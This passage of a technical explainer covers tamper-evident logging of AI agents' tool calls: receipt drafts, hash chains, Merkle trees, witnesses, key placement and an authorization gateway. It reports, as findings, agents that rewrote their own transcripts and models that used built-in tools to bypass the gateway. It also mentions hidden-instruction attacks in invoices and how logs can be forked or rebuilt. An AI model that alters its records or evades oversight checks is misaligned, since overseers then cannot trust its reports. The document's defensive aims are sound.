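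Two signatures from one key do not prove that the proxy signed the request before the payment, because it could have made both afterward and written a false t₁. To rule this out, the proxy has to deposit f_q with an outside party before it sends the request. It could also send the fingerprint to the gateway with the payment. Signet already puts its receipt inside the MCP request, in a field that servers can ignore. If the gateway stores the fingerprint, an auditor can match the gateway's record to the proxy's.

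In a June 2026 draft on delegation, also submitted to the IETF, the user signs even earlier, before the agent starts. The signature covers the limits of the agent's authority, a time window and a hash of the operator's instructions. It can show what the user allowed, but the auditor still needs records of the individual calls to learn what the agent did.

### The draft formats compared

The three drafts make different choices at almost every step.

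| | Farley | Sahu | xkumakichi (XAIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 03, August 2026 | 00, August 2026 | 03, July 2026 |
| Main fields | Tool name and policy decision | Kind of action, details, success or failure | Tool name, success or failure, duration |
| Arguments | Optional hash | Any JSON value, preferably a digest if sensitive | Required hash, without a salt |
| Result | In a separate receipt | Success or failure, with optional details | Success or failure, and a hash of the output |
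| Unique identifier for the call | Not required | Required | None |
| Canonical form | JCS | Its own rules | JCS |
| Signature | Ed25519, with alternatives | Ed25519 | Ed25519 |
| Link to the previous receipt | Optional | Required after the first | None |
| Co-signature | None on the whole receipt | None | Optional, by the party that delegated the call |

Sahu's canonical form puts the main fields in a fixed order and sorts only the keys inside the action's details. Software written for JCS would therefore produce different bytes for the same record. The draft attributes this mixture to existing practice and leaves open whether a later version should adopt JCS.

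XAIP's co-signature comes from whoever gave the agent the task. In the invoice run, this might be the firm's accounting system, which receives the canonical record, checks that the record matches a task it assigned, and signs the same bytes as the agent. The agent could then not invent a co-signed payment on its own. But xkumakichi points out that the accounting system may not have seen the result, and that two signatures add little if one operator controls both keys. The parties could also agree to sign a false record. Unlike in Figuera's scheme, the payment gateway doesn't sign.

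In older XAIP receipts, some programs kept only 16 of the 64 hexadecimal characters in each hash. An attacker could find a collision in the remaining 64 bits with about 2^32 attempts, which is practical. The current version requires all 64 characters.

None of the drafts covers every field in the record of call 3. Farley's is closest to the request record q, and XAIP's is closest to the result record e, but a firm using either would have to add fields and define exactly how to encode them. Sahu compares that draft with seven similar ones, including Toraman (2026), *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*.

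Whichever format it chooses, the firm should have a second program reproduce the fingerprints and signatures before relying on them. All three drafts provide test vectors, which are sample records with the expected results. A reviewer who built an independent verifier for the previous version of Farley's draft found that the draft's sections specified different bytes to sign.

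## Linking the fingerprints so that deletions and reordering show

A signed receipt protects the details of one call but not the full set of receipts. If someone deletes the receipt for call 4, the other three still verify. Deleting the receipt for call 3 leaves a gap in the sequence numbers, but whoever holds the signing key can renumber call 4 and sign it again. To expose such changes, the proxy can make each record depend on the ones before it and regularly give a checkpoint to someone else.

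### The hash chain

A hash chain links the records with this formula:

h_i = H(record_i ‖ h_(i−1))

H is again SHA-256, and ‖ joins two byte strings. The chain starts from an agreed value h_0, such as a hash of the run's identifier and start time. The idea goes back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, according to *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of agent runs.

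To keep the example short, suppose each call in the invoice run has a single record:

```
h_1 = H(record_1 ‖ h_0)    read the invoice
h_2 = H(record_2 ‖ h_1)    look up the supplier
h_3 = H(record_3 ‖ h_2)    pay 4,200 euros
h_4 = H(record_4 ‖ h_3)    write the report
```

The proxy stores each hash beside its record. An auditor starts from h_0, recomputes the hashes in order and compares them with the stored ones. If someone has deleted record 3 and its hash, the auditor computes H(record_4 ‖ h_2) for the last call, which doesn't match the stored h_4. Swapping records 2 and 3 or changing the amount in record 3 also causes a mismatch.

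Deleting record 4, the last in the log, causes no mismatch because the first three records still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' DNA designs, points out that a truncated chain looks the same as a shorter but complete log. Its verifier can therefore check the log against a final hash and an entry count kept separately.

In a scheme from *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), a server signs the opening record of an agent's session, then signs the last hash when the session closes. If the invoice run had to end with such a signature, a log that stopped at call 3 would be visibly unfinished. The auditor would still not know whether someone had removed the ending or the machine had crashed before writing it.

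The chain fixes the order in which the recorder wrote the records, which may differ from the order of the calls. If an agent looks up two suppliers at once, either reply may arrive first. Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) gives simultaneous calls a shared label so an auditor doesn't assume one caused the other.

### Rebuilding the chain

As with a single bare hash, anyone who can rewrite the whole log can delete record 3 and compute a new hash for record 4. In the Agent Flight Recorder prototype, recording and chaining one event took about 48 microseconds. At that speed, an intruder could rebuild a chain of 10,000 records in about half a second.

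Signatures prevent this only if they cover the links. If the proxy signs each record without the previous hash, and the records have no sequence numbers, an intruder can delete record 3, keep the genuine signature on record 4 and recompute the unsigned hashes. The proxy should put the previous hash, h_(i−1), in each record before signing it. Computing the links with a secret key has a similar effect. With either method, someone who has the key can still rebuild the chain.

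*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes a set of tampering tests for the logs of AI agents that look for security flaws. The tests are expected to detect a completely rebuilt chain only if the log's owner regularly deposits the latest hash outside the system that writes the log. If the firm gives h_4 to its auditor as a checkpoint after the run, then deletes record 3 and rebuilds the chain, the new final hash will not match the auditor's copy. The auditor can also use the checkpoint to detect the deletion of record 4, but cannot check records that the proxy adds later until the firm deposits another checkpoint.

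### The Merkle tree

Checking one record against a hash chain takes a lot of data. To prove that record 3 belongs to a chain of 10,000 records, the firm would have to hand over every later record, including many that may be confidential. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, found that proving a randomly chosen event belonged to a chain of 80 million events would take an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB. Their own structure, a form of Merkle tree, needed about 3 KB.

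A *Merkle tree* hashes the records in pairs, then hashes pairs of the results, and continues until a single hash, called the root, remains. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, relies on such trees. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give exact rules for building them. For the invoice run, their rules produce this tree:

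```
leaf_1 = H(00 ‖ record_1)        leaf_3 = H(00 ‖ record_3)
leaf_2 = H(00 ‖ record_2)        leaf_4 = H(00 ‖ record_4)

left   = H(01 ‖ leaf_1 ‖ leaf_2)
right  = H(01 ‖ leaf_3 ‖ leaf_4)

root   = H(01 ‖ left ‖ right)
```

The bytes 00 and 01 distinguish records from the hashes above them. Without these bytes, someone could present the 64 bytes of `left ‖ right` as a single record, and that one-record log would have the same root as the real one.

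Suppose the auditor already has the root, and the firm wants to prove that record 3 is in the tree. It gives her record 3 and an *inclusion proof*, which consists of `leaf_4` and `left`. She then does three things:

1. She hashes record 3 to get `leaf_3`.
2. She combines `leaf_3` with `leaf_4` to get `right`.
3. She combines `left` with `right` and compares the result with the root.

She never receives the other three records, but she gets the hash of record 4, so the firm still needs salts to stop her from testing guesses about that record's contents.

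Each level of the tree adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A tree with k full levels above its leaves holds 2^k records. Since 2^13 is 8,192 and 2^14 is 16,384, a tree of 10,000 records needs 14 levels. Its inclusion proofs therefore contain at most 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes in total. Doubling the number of records adds only 32 bytes to the maximum proof size.

The auditor may also want to know whether a longer log still contains everything from an earlier checkpoint. Suppose she received a root after call 3:

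```
old_root = H(01 ‖ left ‖ leaf_3)
```

After call 4, the firm gives her the new root and a *consistency proof* made up of the hashes `left`, `leaf_3` and `leaf_4`. She uses the first two hashes to recompute the old root, and all three to recompute the new one. If both match, the firm has only added to the log and the first three records are unchanged. If the firm had changed record 2, it would need to find a hash collision to produce a proof that matched both roots. For n records, a consistency proof has at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 15 for a log of 10,000 records.

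Crosby and Wallach also extended the tree to prove that search results are complete. Each node could store the largest payment below it and include that figure in its hash. If an auditor asked for every payment over 1,000 euros, the firm could skip any branch with a maximum of 1,000 or less, and the auditor could check that it had skipped no others. This works only if whoever submitted the records entered the amounts correctly.

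Adding a record to a chain takes less work than adding one to a tree, but Crosby and Wallach argue that this advantage disappears once anyone audits the log. They also stress that auditing is necessary, because an operator who knows that nobody will audit a particular checkpoint can tamper with the records it covers.

### Different histories for different readers

An operator can also keep two versions of the log from the start. Suppose the firm shows its auditor a log in which call 3 pays the supplier 4,200 euros, and shows its bank a log in which call 3 pays 2,400. The two logs share their first two records and then diverge, which is called a *fork*. Both have valid signatures, hashes and inclusion proofs, so neither the auditor nor the bank can detect the fork by examining its own copy.

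Comparing checkpoints can reveal whether the firm has signed conflicting histories of the same log. Two different roots for the log at the same size, both signed by the firm, prove that it has. If the conflicting histories have different lengths, the firm cannot produce a consistency proof between them.

Certificate Transparency doesn't specify how readers should make this comparison. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can show different clients inconsistent views, so they say each log must be treated as a trusted third party. Clients could exchange checkpoints directly, a method called gossip, but this is hard to arrange among many clients who don't know one another. *Fortress* (2026) explores using people's existing contacts, such as those in a messaging app.

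*Think Global, Act Local* (2020) assigns the comparison to *witnesses*, independent parties that receive checkpoints from the log. A witness doesn't have to store the records. It remembers the last checkpoint it accepted and asks for a consistency proof before accepting another. If readers accept only checkpoints that enough witnesses have signed, they can reject a fork before relying on it. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed an early version, in which software rejects any statement from an authority, such as a software update, unless a group of witnesses has also signed it.

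Requiring more signatures increases the number of dishonest witnesses the firm needs to deceive both the auditor and the bank. Suppose the auditor and the bank use the same list of n witnesses, and each requires q signatures. The firm then needs q signatures on each version, so at least 2q − n witnesses must sign both. An honest witness will refuse, because neither version extends the other. The firm therefore fails if fewer than 2q − n witnesses are dishonest. With five witnesses and four required signatures, at least three would have to sign both versions, so the scheme can tolerate two dishonest witnesses. With three required signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough to deceive both. If the auditor and the bank relied on entirely different witnesses, the firm could show each group of witnesses a different version.

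The checking software also has to count witnesses or logs correctly. INCIBE's security advisory *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) describes a flaw in a library for Sigstore, a widely used system for signing software. An administrator could require confirmation from several logs, but the library didn't check that the confirmations came from different logs, so a single compromised log could meet that requirement. Version 1.2.0 of the library fixed the flaw.

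The invoice firm would probably not want to publish its records. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, describes a log that stays with its owner, who sends only checkpoints to witnesses. Each checkpoint contains the log's current size, a commitment to its contents, and the same two values from the previous checkpoint. The witness must check that the previous values match the last checkpoint it accepted. If they don't, it must refuse to sign and treat the mismatch as evidence that someone changed the log.

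Mih also requires the owner to announce the maximum time between checkpoints, so that witnesses notice when one is missing. Without this rule, the owner could wait to see how a payment turned out before committing to a record of it.

The draft says that a witnessed log can establish "completeness", by which it means only that nobody has removed an entry covered by a checkpoint. The log can't be used to detect calls that the firm never recorded, or a second log under another name. An auditor should therefore settle in advance, perhaps in her contract with the firm, which log the firm will use.

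### Whom a checkpoint requires one to trust

The simplest way for a firm to record a checkpoint is to send another party a *signed digest*, which is a root that the firm has signed. The firm can also have a *timestamping authority* sign the root together with the current time, submit the root to a transparency log with witnesses, or write it to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. The table compares these options by whom an auditor has to trust.

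| Method | Whom or what the auditor has to trust | How a firm might still mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | Whoever kept the copy | Send different roots to different recipients |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's clock and its control of its key | Obtain timestamps for two histories and later show only one |
| Transparency log with witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | Use another log, or find readers who share no witnesses |
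| Public blockchain | The network's ability to keep running and preserve its past entries | Write a second history from another account |

A timestamp makes it hard to rewrite the log much later. If the firm changed the March records in June, the new root could only get a June timestamp. Timestamps don't help if the firm prepared both versions of the records in March, because the timestamping authority doesn't check whether one root follows from another.

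Every method in the table shows only the latest time a record could have been created. Brömme (2026) notes in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that the call itself may have happened well before the checkpoint.

Transparency logs are already widely used for software. The Go project keeps the hashes of published packages in one, so an attacker who releases a malicious version can't hide the entry from people who monitor the log (Trail of Bits, *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log*, 2025). Sigstore runs a public log called Rekor for software signatures.

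Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain allows two organisations to settle a dispute if they never agreed on a neutral party beforehand. This seems somewhat overstated, because each operator must still announce which blockchain account and contract (a program stored on the blockchain) it uses, and an auditor has to learn this from a reliable source. Their comparison also assumes that users of a transparency log have to trust its operator, and doesn't account for witnesses, which reduce the need for that trust. They accept that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already chosen an auditor.

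The invoice firm may only need to send each day's root to the auditor, because she can trust her own copy. A public method becomes useful if the firm later has to convince someone, such as the supplier, who trusts neither the firm nor the auditor.

### Testing the layers in Agent Flight Recorder

Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and a blockchain. It chains every event and groups the events into batches, which the paper calls epochs. When batch t is full, the recorder computes its Merkle root M_t and links it to the previous batch:

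R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_(t−1))

The recorder writes to the blockchain only R_t and a pointer to the previous batch. If someone deletes an entire batch, the next batch's pointer will refer to a missing root.

The researchers tested five configurations, starting with plain JSON logging and adding one layer at a time, to find out what each layer contributed. They recorded 10,000 simulated events in each of 30 runs and measured how long each event took.

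| Configuration | Layer added | Median time per event | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain JSON logging | 20.3 µs | 272 |
| Schema | Structured fields in deterministic CBOR | 6.0 µs | 476 |
| Chain | Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 |
| Merkle | Merkle tree for every 100 events | 48.8 µs | 512 |
| Full | Signed root for the blockchain | 47.6 µs | 512 |

The complete system took about 48 microseconds for a typical event, 27 more than plain logging. Most of the increase came from the hash chain. The event that closed each batch took much longer, about 4 milliseconds to build the tree and about 30 when the recorder also had to sign a blockchain transaction. These figures exclude the time to send the transaction. A delay of 48 microseconds would hardly matter for call 3, because a request to a payment gateway usually takes far longer.

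The researchers then tampered with a log of 10,000 events. They tried each type of attack at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its last two events.

| Attack | Baseline and Schema | Chain | Merkle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

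The chain detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, or 90% of each. It missed only changes to the final event, which has no later record to expose them. The 90% isn't a useful estimate of the chance of detecting a real attacker, who would not choose positions at random. Someone who wanted to hide the most recent payment would succeed every time against the chain alone.

The Merkle tree caught changes to the final event because the recorder had already stored that event's hash in the tree. The results for the chain and the tree assume that the attacker leaves the stored hashes alone. An intruder who controlled the machine could recompute both the chain and the tree, and only a root already on the blockchain, or another copy outside the machine, would expose the change.

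Every configuration without the blockchain failed to detect forks. To test the full system, the researchers recorded a second version of the log and compared its roots with those saved for the original. The roots differed for every forked batch. Comparing the roots with one held by an independent witness would reveal the same mismatch.

### Cost and exposure

Smaller batches leave new events unprotected for less time but require more blockchain transactions. Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 transactions to a test network and measured the computation each one needed. From this they projected the cost of recording 100,000 events on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and on a layer-2 chain, a cheaper network that processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum. The table is based on a rate of one event per second.

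| Events per batch | Exposure window | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 8 minutes 20 seconds | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 16 minutes 40 seconds | $689 | $0.23 |

The dollar figures depend on assumed transaction fees and a price of $2,500 for ether, Ethereum's currency, and both change often. The window also depends on how often the agent makes calls. If the invoice agent handled ten invoices a day and made four calls for each, a batch of 100 events would take two and a half days to fill. The firm should therefore close a batch after a fixed time, even if it is not full, and save the root immediately after a large payment.

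The window grows if the blockchain is unavailable, because the agent keeps working while its new records remain unprotected. An operator could also delay a root deliberately. The paper suggests having someone monitor how regularly the roots appear.

The researchers evaluated the system mostly on simulated events. They also replayed five real runs of a coding agent, which contained only 38 events in total, and found that the full system added about 14 microseconds per event over plain logging. They ran each tampering test once and didn't compare the blockchain with signed digests, timestamps or a transparency log. The results are good evidence that the recorder is fast and that its layers work as designed, but not that it needs a blockchain.

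The paper also reports that auditors could search the structured records more precisely. A text search for safety checks on the agent's actions returned 79 events, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned just that one. This benefit comes from the choice of fields, so a log without hashes could provide it too.

### Disclosing one call

In a dispute over call 3, the firm may want to show an outsider the record of that call and keep the rest private. Agent Flight Recorder splits each event into two parts. The *payload* contains the full details, and the recorder encrypts it. The *event record* contains the payload's hash, the tool's name, the time and a few other fields. Only the event record goes into the chain and the tree.

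Each payload has its own encryption key. The recorder derives these keys with HKDF, a standard function that turns one secret into many keys:

```
K_t     = HKDF(master secret, batch t)
k_(t,i) = HKDF(K_t, event i)
```

The firm gives the outsider the event record for call 3, the encrypted payload, its key k_(t,i) and an inclusion proof. She decrypts the payload, checks that its hash matches the one in the event record, and uses the proof to check the record against the root on the blockchain. She can't derive K_t from k_(t,i), so she can't decrypt any other event.

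The protection depends on which key the firm has to disclose. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that a court could demand K_t, which would decrypt every event in the batch. Deriving each event's key k_(t,i) from K_t also makes it hard to erase a single event, because if the firm deletes only k_(t,i), anyone with K_t can compute it again.

The event record may also reveal more than the firm intends. It shows the tool's name and the time, so an outsider could learn when the firm makes payments. It also contains a hash of the unencrypted payload. The paper doesn't describe adding a salt, so an outsider could guess a predictable payload as easily as with the unsalted receipt for call 3.

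The firm also has to keep the payloads. The blockchain stores only the 32-byte root and a pointer, so if the firm loses the only copy of the encrypted payload for call 3, nobody can recover the account number or the amount from the root.

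## Deciding who can use the signing key: process, kernel or another machine

The auditor needs to know which people and programs could have used the key to sign the record of call 3. This depends mostly on whether the firm keeps the key in the agent's own process, in a separate process, in the kernel or on another machine.

### Stealing a key and misusing it

An attacker who copies the key can sign records on any computer, with any date, for as long as auditors accept that key. Even without copying the key, an attacker may be able to send false input to the software that holds it. This works only while the attacker can reach that software, which can count or refuse requests, but the signatures on the false records still pass verification.

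Linux developers discussed this difference in 2018. Howells argued that if nobody can read the kernel's memory, nobody can retrieve the encryption keys in it. Another developer gave the example of a web server whose database keys are stored safely in the kernel. An intruder could still steal millions of customer records by making the server query the database with those keys. Howells replied that he had been thinking of disk encryption, where the key has to stay in memory and a root process that can read all memory can extract it.

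An attacker's gain from misusing the key depends on where the signer gets its information about a call. Some signers accept a description of the call from the harness, so a compromised harness can get a signed record of a payment that never happened. An MCP proxy forwards the call and signs what it sent. A compromised harness could still make the proxy send a payment to the wrong account, but the signed record would show that account.

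*PCM* (2026) describes a protocol for signed messages between agents and lists several attacks that don't require a stolen key. In one, an agent reports that its own tool call succeeded, so the protocol doesn't accept such reports as proof. In another, a log records a web request under another tool's name, and the record then counts as proof that some software passed its tests.

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* tries to limit misuse by making the agent request signatures from a separate keystore, in a session tied to the user's exact prompt. The session records the prompt before the agent reads any outside text, and the agent can't change the record afterwards, so instructions hidden in an invoice can't alter it. This would help less if the user had typed only "pay this invoice", because the hidden text could still change which account the agent thought the invoice named.

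### The placements compared

The table shows what each adversary from the first section could do if it attacked the agent's machine. "Theft" means it could copy the key. "Misuse" means it could get the signer to sign misleading records but not copy the key.

| Adversary | Key in the agent's process | Key in a separate process | Key in the kernel | Key on another machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misled agent | Theft, if its tools can read the key | Misuse, if its tools can reach the signer | Misuse, if its tools can reach the signer | Misuse, if its tools can reach the signer |
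| Compromised harness | Theft | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse |
| Root user | Theft | Theft | Misuse, and theft unless the kernel prevents it | Misuse |
| Compromised kernel | Theft | Theft | Theft | Misuse |
| Someone with physical access | Theft | Theft | Theft | Misuse |
| The operator | Theft | Theft | Theft | Theft, if it also runs that machine |

Moving the key further from the agent makes it harder to steal, but a compromised harness can misuse the key whether it is held in the process, in the kernel or on another machine. How much the harness can falsify depends on what the signer observes directly.

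### In the agent's process, or beside it

The simplest option is for the harness to load the key from a file and sign its own records. Every library in the harness can then use the key. The agent's tools usually run with the user's privileges, so a command that the agent runs with `run_command` can read the key file if the user can. In the experiments in *Ring-0 by Default*, two of the three agents rewrote their own transcripts when run in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Signing the transcripts would not have helped if the agents could also use the key.

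A firm can instead run the signer as a separate process under a different user account from the harness. The kernel then stops the harness from reading the key file or the signer's memory. The separation is much weaker if both processes share an account, because the harness can read the signer's files and may be able to attach a debugger to it.

*PCM* recommends a signer with only a few functions, such as deciding whether to allow an action, recording it and signing the record. The language model, its prompt and the code that plans its actions are then outside the trusted computing base. The kernel and root remain inside it, because both can read the signer's memory.

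The signer can also use different keys for different kinds of statement. The proxy in *Epistemic Guard* has five, so a statement from the user can't pass as a tool's result. It has no function for signing the model's own prose. But it derives all five keys from one master seed, so anyone who copied the seed could recreate them all.

### PunkGo's two levels of adversary

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a recorder for AI agents on personal computers. Its central component is called a "kernel", but it is an ordinary user-space program. When an agent submits an action, the program checks that the agent has permission and enough usage budget, adds the action to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt.

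Zhang distinguishes two levels of adversary. A Level 1 adversary is an agent or other component without special privileges. It can reach the log only through PunkGo's interface, which has no command for changing or deleting an entry. A Level 2 adversary has root, so it can stop PunkGo, edit the stored records and rebuild the tree. Zhang says that PunkGo does not currently defend against Level 2, and leaves protection by special hardware to future work.

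In one experiment, Zhang submitted five actions and then edited the third directly in the database. The edited record no longer matched its stored hash, and its inclusion proof failed against the tree's original root. But the test left the tree and its root unchanged, and someone with root access to the machine could recompute both to match the edit. PunkGo doesn't yet deposit its tree roots with anyone else, though it exports signed copies that its user could deposit.

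Even a Level 1 adversary can get false statements into the log. PunkGo doesn't carry out actions itself. An agent that runs a program reports the program's exit code and hashes of its input and output. PunkGo checks the format of the report but not whether the hashes refer to real data. Zhang acknowledges that PunkGo records what agents claim, and argues that a fixed record of who claimed what is still useful in a dispute.

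The paper also claims "completeness", but only for actions that pass the permission and budget checks. In a test with 20 actions, PunkGo recorded all 15 that it allowed and none of the five that it refused, so an auditor would not learn from the log that an agent had repeatedly tried to open forbidden files. The paper sometimes calls PunkGo a "verified kernel", although its proofs are sketches that no software has checked.

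PunkGo is fast enough for personal use, taking a median of at most 1.3 milliseconds per action and handling about 400 actions a second. It can give the computer's owner a reliable record of what the agents reported. But the owner usually has root access, so the log alone shouldn't convince someone who distrusts the owner.

### What a kernel-held key gains

A process in user space can't directly read the kernel's memory, so a compromised harness can't copy a key stored there. The kernel can also sign a record before any user-space program handles it. Standard Linux auditing instead passes unsigned records to `auditd`, which could alter them before writing them to disk. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes Nitro as the first tamper-evident logging system implemented entirely in eBPF, so it can protect records while they are still in the kernel.

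*Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2023) works out when a kernel signature helps. It considers remote attestation, in which a computer gives an outsider signed evidence about the software it is running. In its example, a virus checker in user space examines the rest of the system, and a program in the kernel examines the virus checker. An attacker has already corrupted the virus checker, so the kernel program's report is incriminating. The paper compares three ways of delivering this report to the outsider:

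1. The kernel program gives the report to the virus checker, which adds its own findings and sends everything on. The corrupt checker changes the report to say that nothing is wrong.
2. The kernel program also sends a copy through a second user-space program. To hide the problem, the attacker now has to alter both copies, but the second program may be easy to corrupt too.
3. The kernel signs the report before the virus checker receives it. The checker can still change the report, but it can't get a new kernel signature for the altered version. The outsider's signature check fails.

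The paper generalizes this by tracking the set T of places where someone could alter the report without detection. For an unsigned report, T contains every place in the system. A signature made at place p changes the set to

T ∩ {p}

so after the kernel signs, T contains only the kernel. For the invoice run, a kernel recorder could sign its record of the connection to the payment gateway before passing the record to user space. A corrupt program there could delete the record but couldn't change the gateway's address without invalidating the signature.

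The result assumes that every component in a place can use that place's key, and that no component elsewhere can. A kernel signature therefore offers no protection against other code in the kernel, which could alter the report and have it signed again. The paper proves that some opportunity for tampering remains for nearly every measurement. At best, a designer can confine that opportunity to the place that made the measurement, by signing the evidence before it leaves. The paper treats a measuring program that gives false results from the start as a separate problem.

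The assumption also overstates the security of user-space signatures on an ordinary machine. The kernel can read a process's memory, so it can copy any key the process holds. Adding the harness's signature to the kernel's would therefore not protect against a corrupt kernel.

### What it costs

A firm that relies on a signing key held in the kernel has to trust the whole kernel and every module it loads. Modules are code, often device drivers, that Linux can add while running. They share the kernel's memory, so a module for a network card could read the key. The firm must also trust anyone who can gain kernel privileges, for example by exploiting a driver bug.

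These parties could already steal a key from a user-space process, so moving it into the kernel doesn't give them new access. But they couldn't steal a key kept on another machine. Signing code in the kernel also runs with kernel privileges, so a serious bug in it could endanger the whole machine.

The operator can still sign a false history. The firm's administrator could install a modified kernel that copies the signing key, then rebuild the log without a payment the firm wants to hide. As with any rebuilt chain, the auditor would need an earlier checkpoint or an outside record to detect the change.

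The firm could have the kernel create a new key at each start and never write the key to disk. Then the administrator could not recover an old key by restarting with a modified kernel. But after every restart, the auditor would need to confirm that the new public key came from the approved kernel. A separate chip called a TPM can help with this check, and can also hold keys outside the kernel's memory.

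A root user may not need the key to mislead the auditor. If the kernel signs a record of each system call and root runs a script that opens the invoice and sends 612 bytes to the gateway, the records will be accurate, but the auditor might attribute the calls to the agent. The records should therefore identify the exact program that made each call, as well as its process name.

### How far Linux can keep root away from the key

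Module signing is the first of two main ways Linux can restrict what root can do to the kernel. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel module signing facility*, a kernel in permissive mode loads unsigned modules and only marks itself as tainted. In restrictive mode, it loads only modules with a valid signature from a trusted key. An auditor who relies on a kernel-held key should check that the machine uses restrictive mode and ask for the list of trusted keys, which root can display.

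Module signing depends on a second private key. The documentation says this key must be destroyed or moved somewhere secure after the kernel is built, because malware could use it to sign a malicious module. If the firm builds its own kernel, it could keep the key and later sign a module that copies the record-signing key. A valid module signature also doesn't rule out bugs in the module.

The second restriction is *lockdown*, which became part of Linux in version 5.4. Matthew Garrett, who worked on it, explains on his blog, mjg59, that root was always separate from the kernel but had many ways to modify it. Lockdown has two modes. *Integrity mode* stops root from changing the running kernel. *Confidentiality mode* also stops root from reading kernel memory that might contain secrets.

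According to Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)*, lockdown blocks or restricts features including direct access to memory through `/dev/mem`, loading unsigned modules and switching to an unsigned kernel without a full restart. Lockdown also forbids unencrypted hibernation, which would save the kernel's memory, including any signing key, to a disk that someone could read later.

The choice of mode can affect whether root can read a signing key. Ubuntu's *Kernel protections* states that Ubuntu has enabled integrity mode since version 20.04. On such a machine, root can't use the blocked features to replace the signing code, but may still be able to read the key. A patch discussion involving Garrett (2019) describes how an eBPF program could read private keys from kernel memory and pass them to user space. The patch restricts the relevant eBPF functions in confidentiality mode.

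However, confidentiality mode can interfere with recording. Linux has no good way to mark which parts of kernel memory hold secrets, so this mode blocks access to all of it, even by legitimate tracing tools. An eBPF recorder that reads file names from kernel memory might stop working. Garrett recommends that general-purpose Linux distributions use only integrity mode. A server that only runs the invoice agent could reasonably use confidentiality mode, but the firm would probably have to rely on the built-in audit system or put its recorder in a signed kernel module.

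Lockdown is more useful against an intruder than against the operator. Root can't turn it off while the machine is running, but readers of mjg59 who had turned it on by hand found that a restart turned it off. An operator who controls the startup settings can disable lockdown or install a different kernel. Without separate evidence of which kernel was running, the auditor has only the operator's word that lockdown was on.

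### If the kernel uses a shared key

A kernel that records many system calls might use a MAC for each record, because MACs take less computation than signatures. But the auditor would need the same key to check the records, and could forge records with it. If the firm denied making a record that the auditor presented, a judge couldn't tell from the MAC which of them had made it.

The kernel could instead use MACs for individual records and sign the Merkle root of each batch with a private key. The auditor can check that signature but can't create one, so a judge could rule her out as the forger. The firm could also deposit a checkpoint with a witness before giving the auditor the MAC key, so that a record she forged later would not match it. Neither method stops the firm from creating a false record before it signs the root or deposits the checkpoint.

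### On another machine

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, moves the keys and the log to a separate machine that the agent has no credentials to enter. This machine, the authorization gateway, decides whether each tool call may proceed. It is different from the payment gateway in the invoice example. It works as follows:

1. A user sends an instruction with an HMAC, made with a key that the user and the authorization gateway share. The HMAC covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a random value that can be used only once.
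2. The gateway checks the HMAC and, by default, rejects a message whose timestamp is more than 300 seconds off.
3. For each tool call, the harness must cite the latest verified message. The gateway checks whether that user may make the call with those arguments.
4. It adds its decision to a hash chain and tells the harness whether to proceed.

If the firm used this system, a root user on the agent's machine could not edit the log or change the payment limits. But by default the harness carries out the approved call, so the log shows that the authorization gateway allowed call 3 but doesn't show whether the payment took place. In an optional mode, the gateway adds the password after approving the call and forwards the call itself. The agent's machine then never needs to hold the password, so `pay.py` would have no password to log in with.

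Like a proxy, the authorization gateway misses calls that take another route. When Kodathala tested two agent harnesses with their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway. To prevent this, the firm would have to disable the tools or block the agent's other network routes. Kodathala provides a program that checks a harness's settings for overlapping tools.

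Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios. The 14 models that completed all eight each refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. The gateway blocked every dangerous call the models attempted. Kodathala points out that this is unsurprising, because the policy already denied those tools to the user.

A second test is closer to the invoice agent. In a simulated bank, attackers hid instructions in text the agent read. The gateway allowed payments only to known payees and blocked all seven calls the attackers directed, including payments and password changes. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. The attackers' instructions ran under the real user's identity, so checking who sent the message made no difference. Kodathala attributes the result to the list of payees, which any system could have enforced. Keeping the key on another machine would not by itself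 have stopped this kind of misuse.

### Rewriting the log on the other machine

The authorization gateway's log is a plain SHA-256 chain, so its administrator could rebuild it without any key. Kodathala states that if someone with privileged access rewrites the whole log, the change is detectable only if the latest hash was already saved elsewhere. The gateway can supply that hash, but the operator has to arrange for it to be saved.

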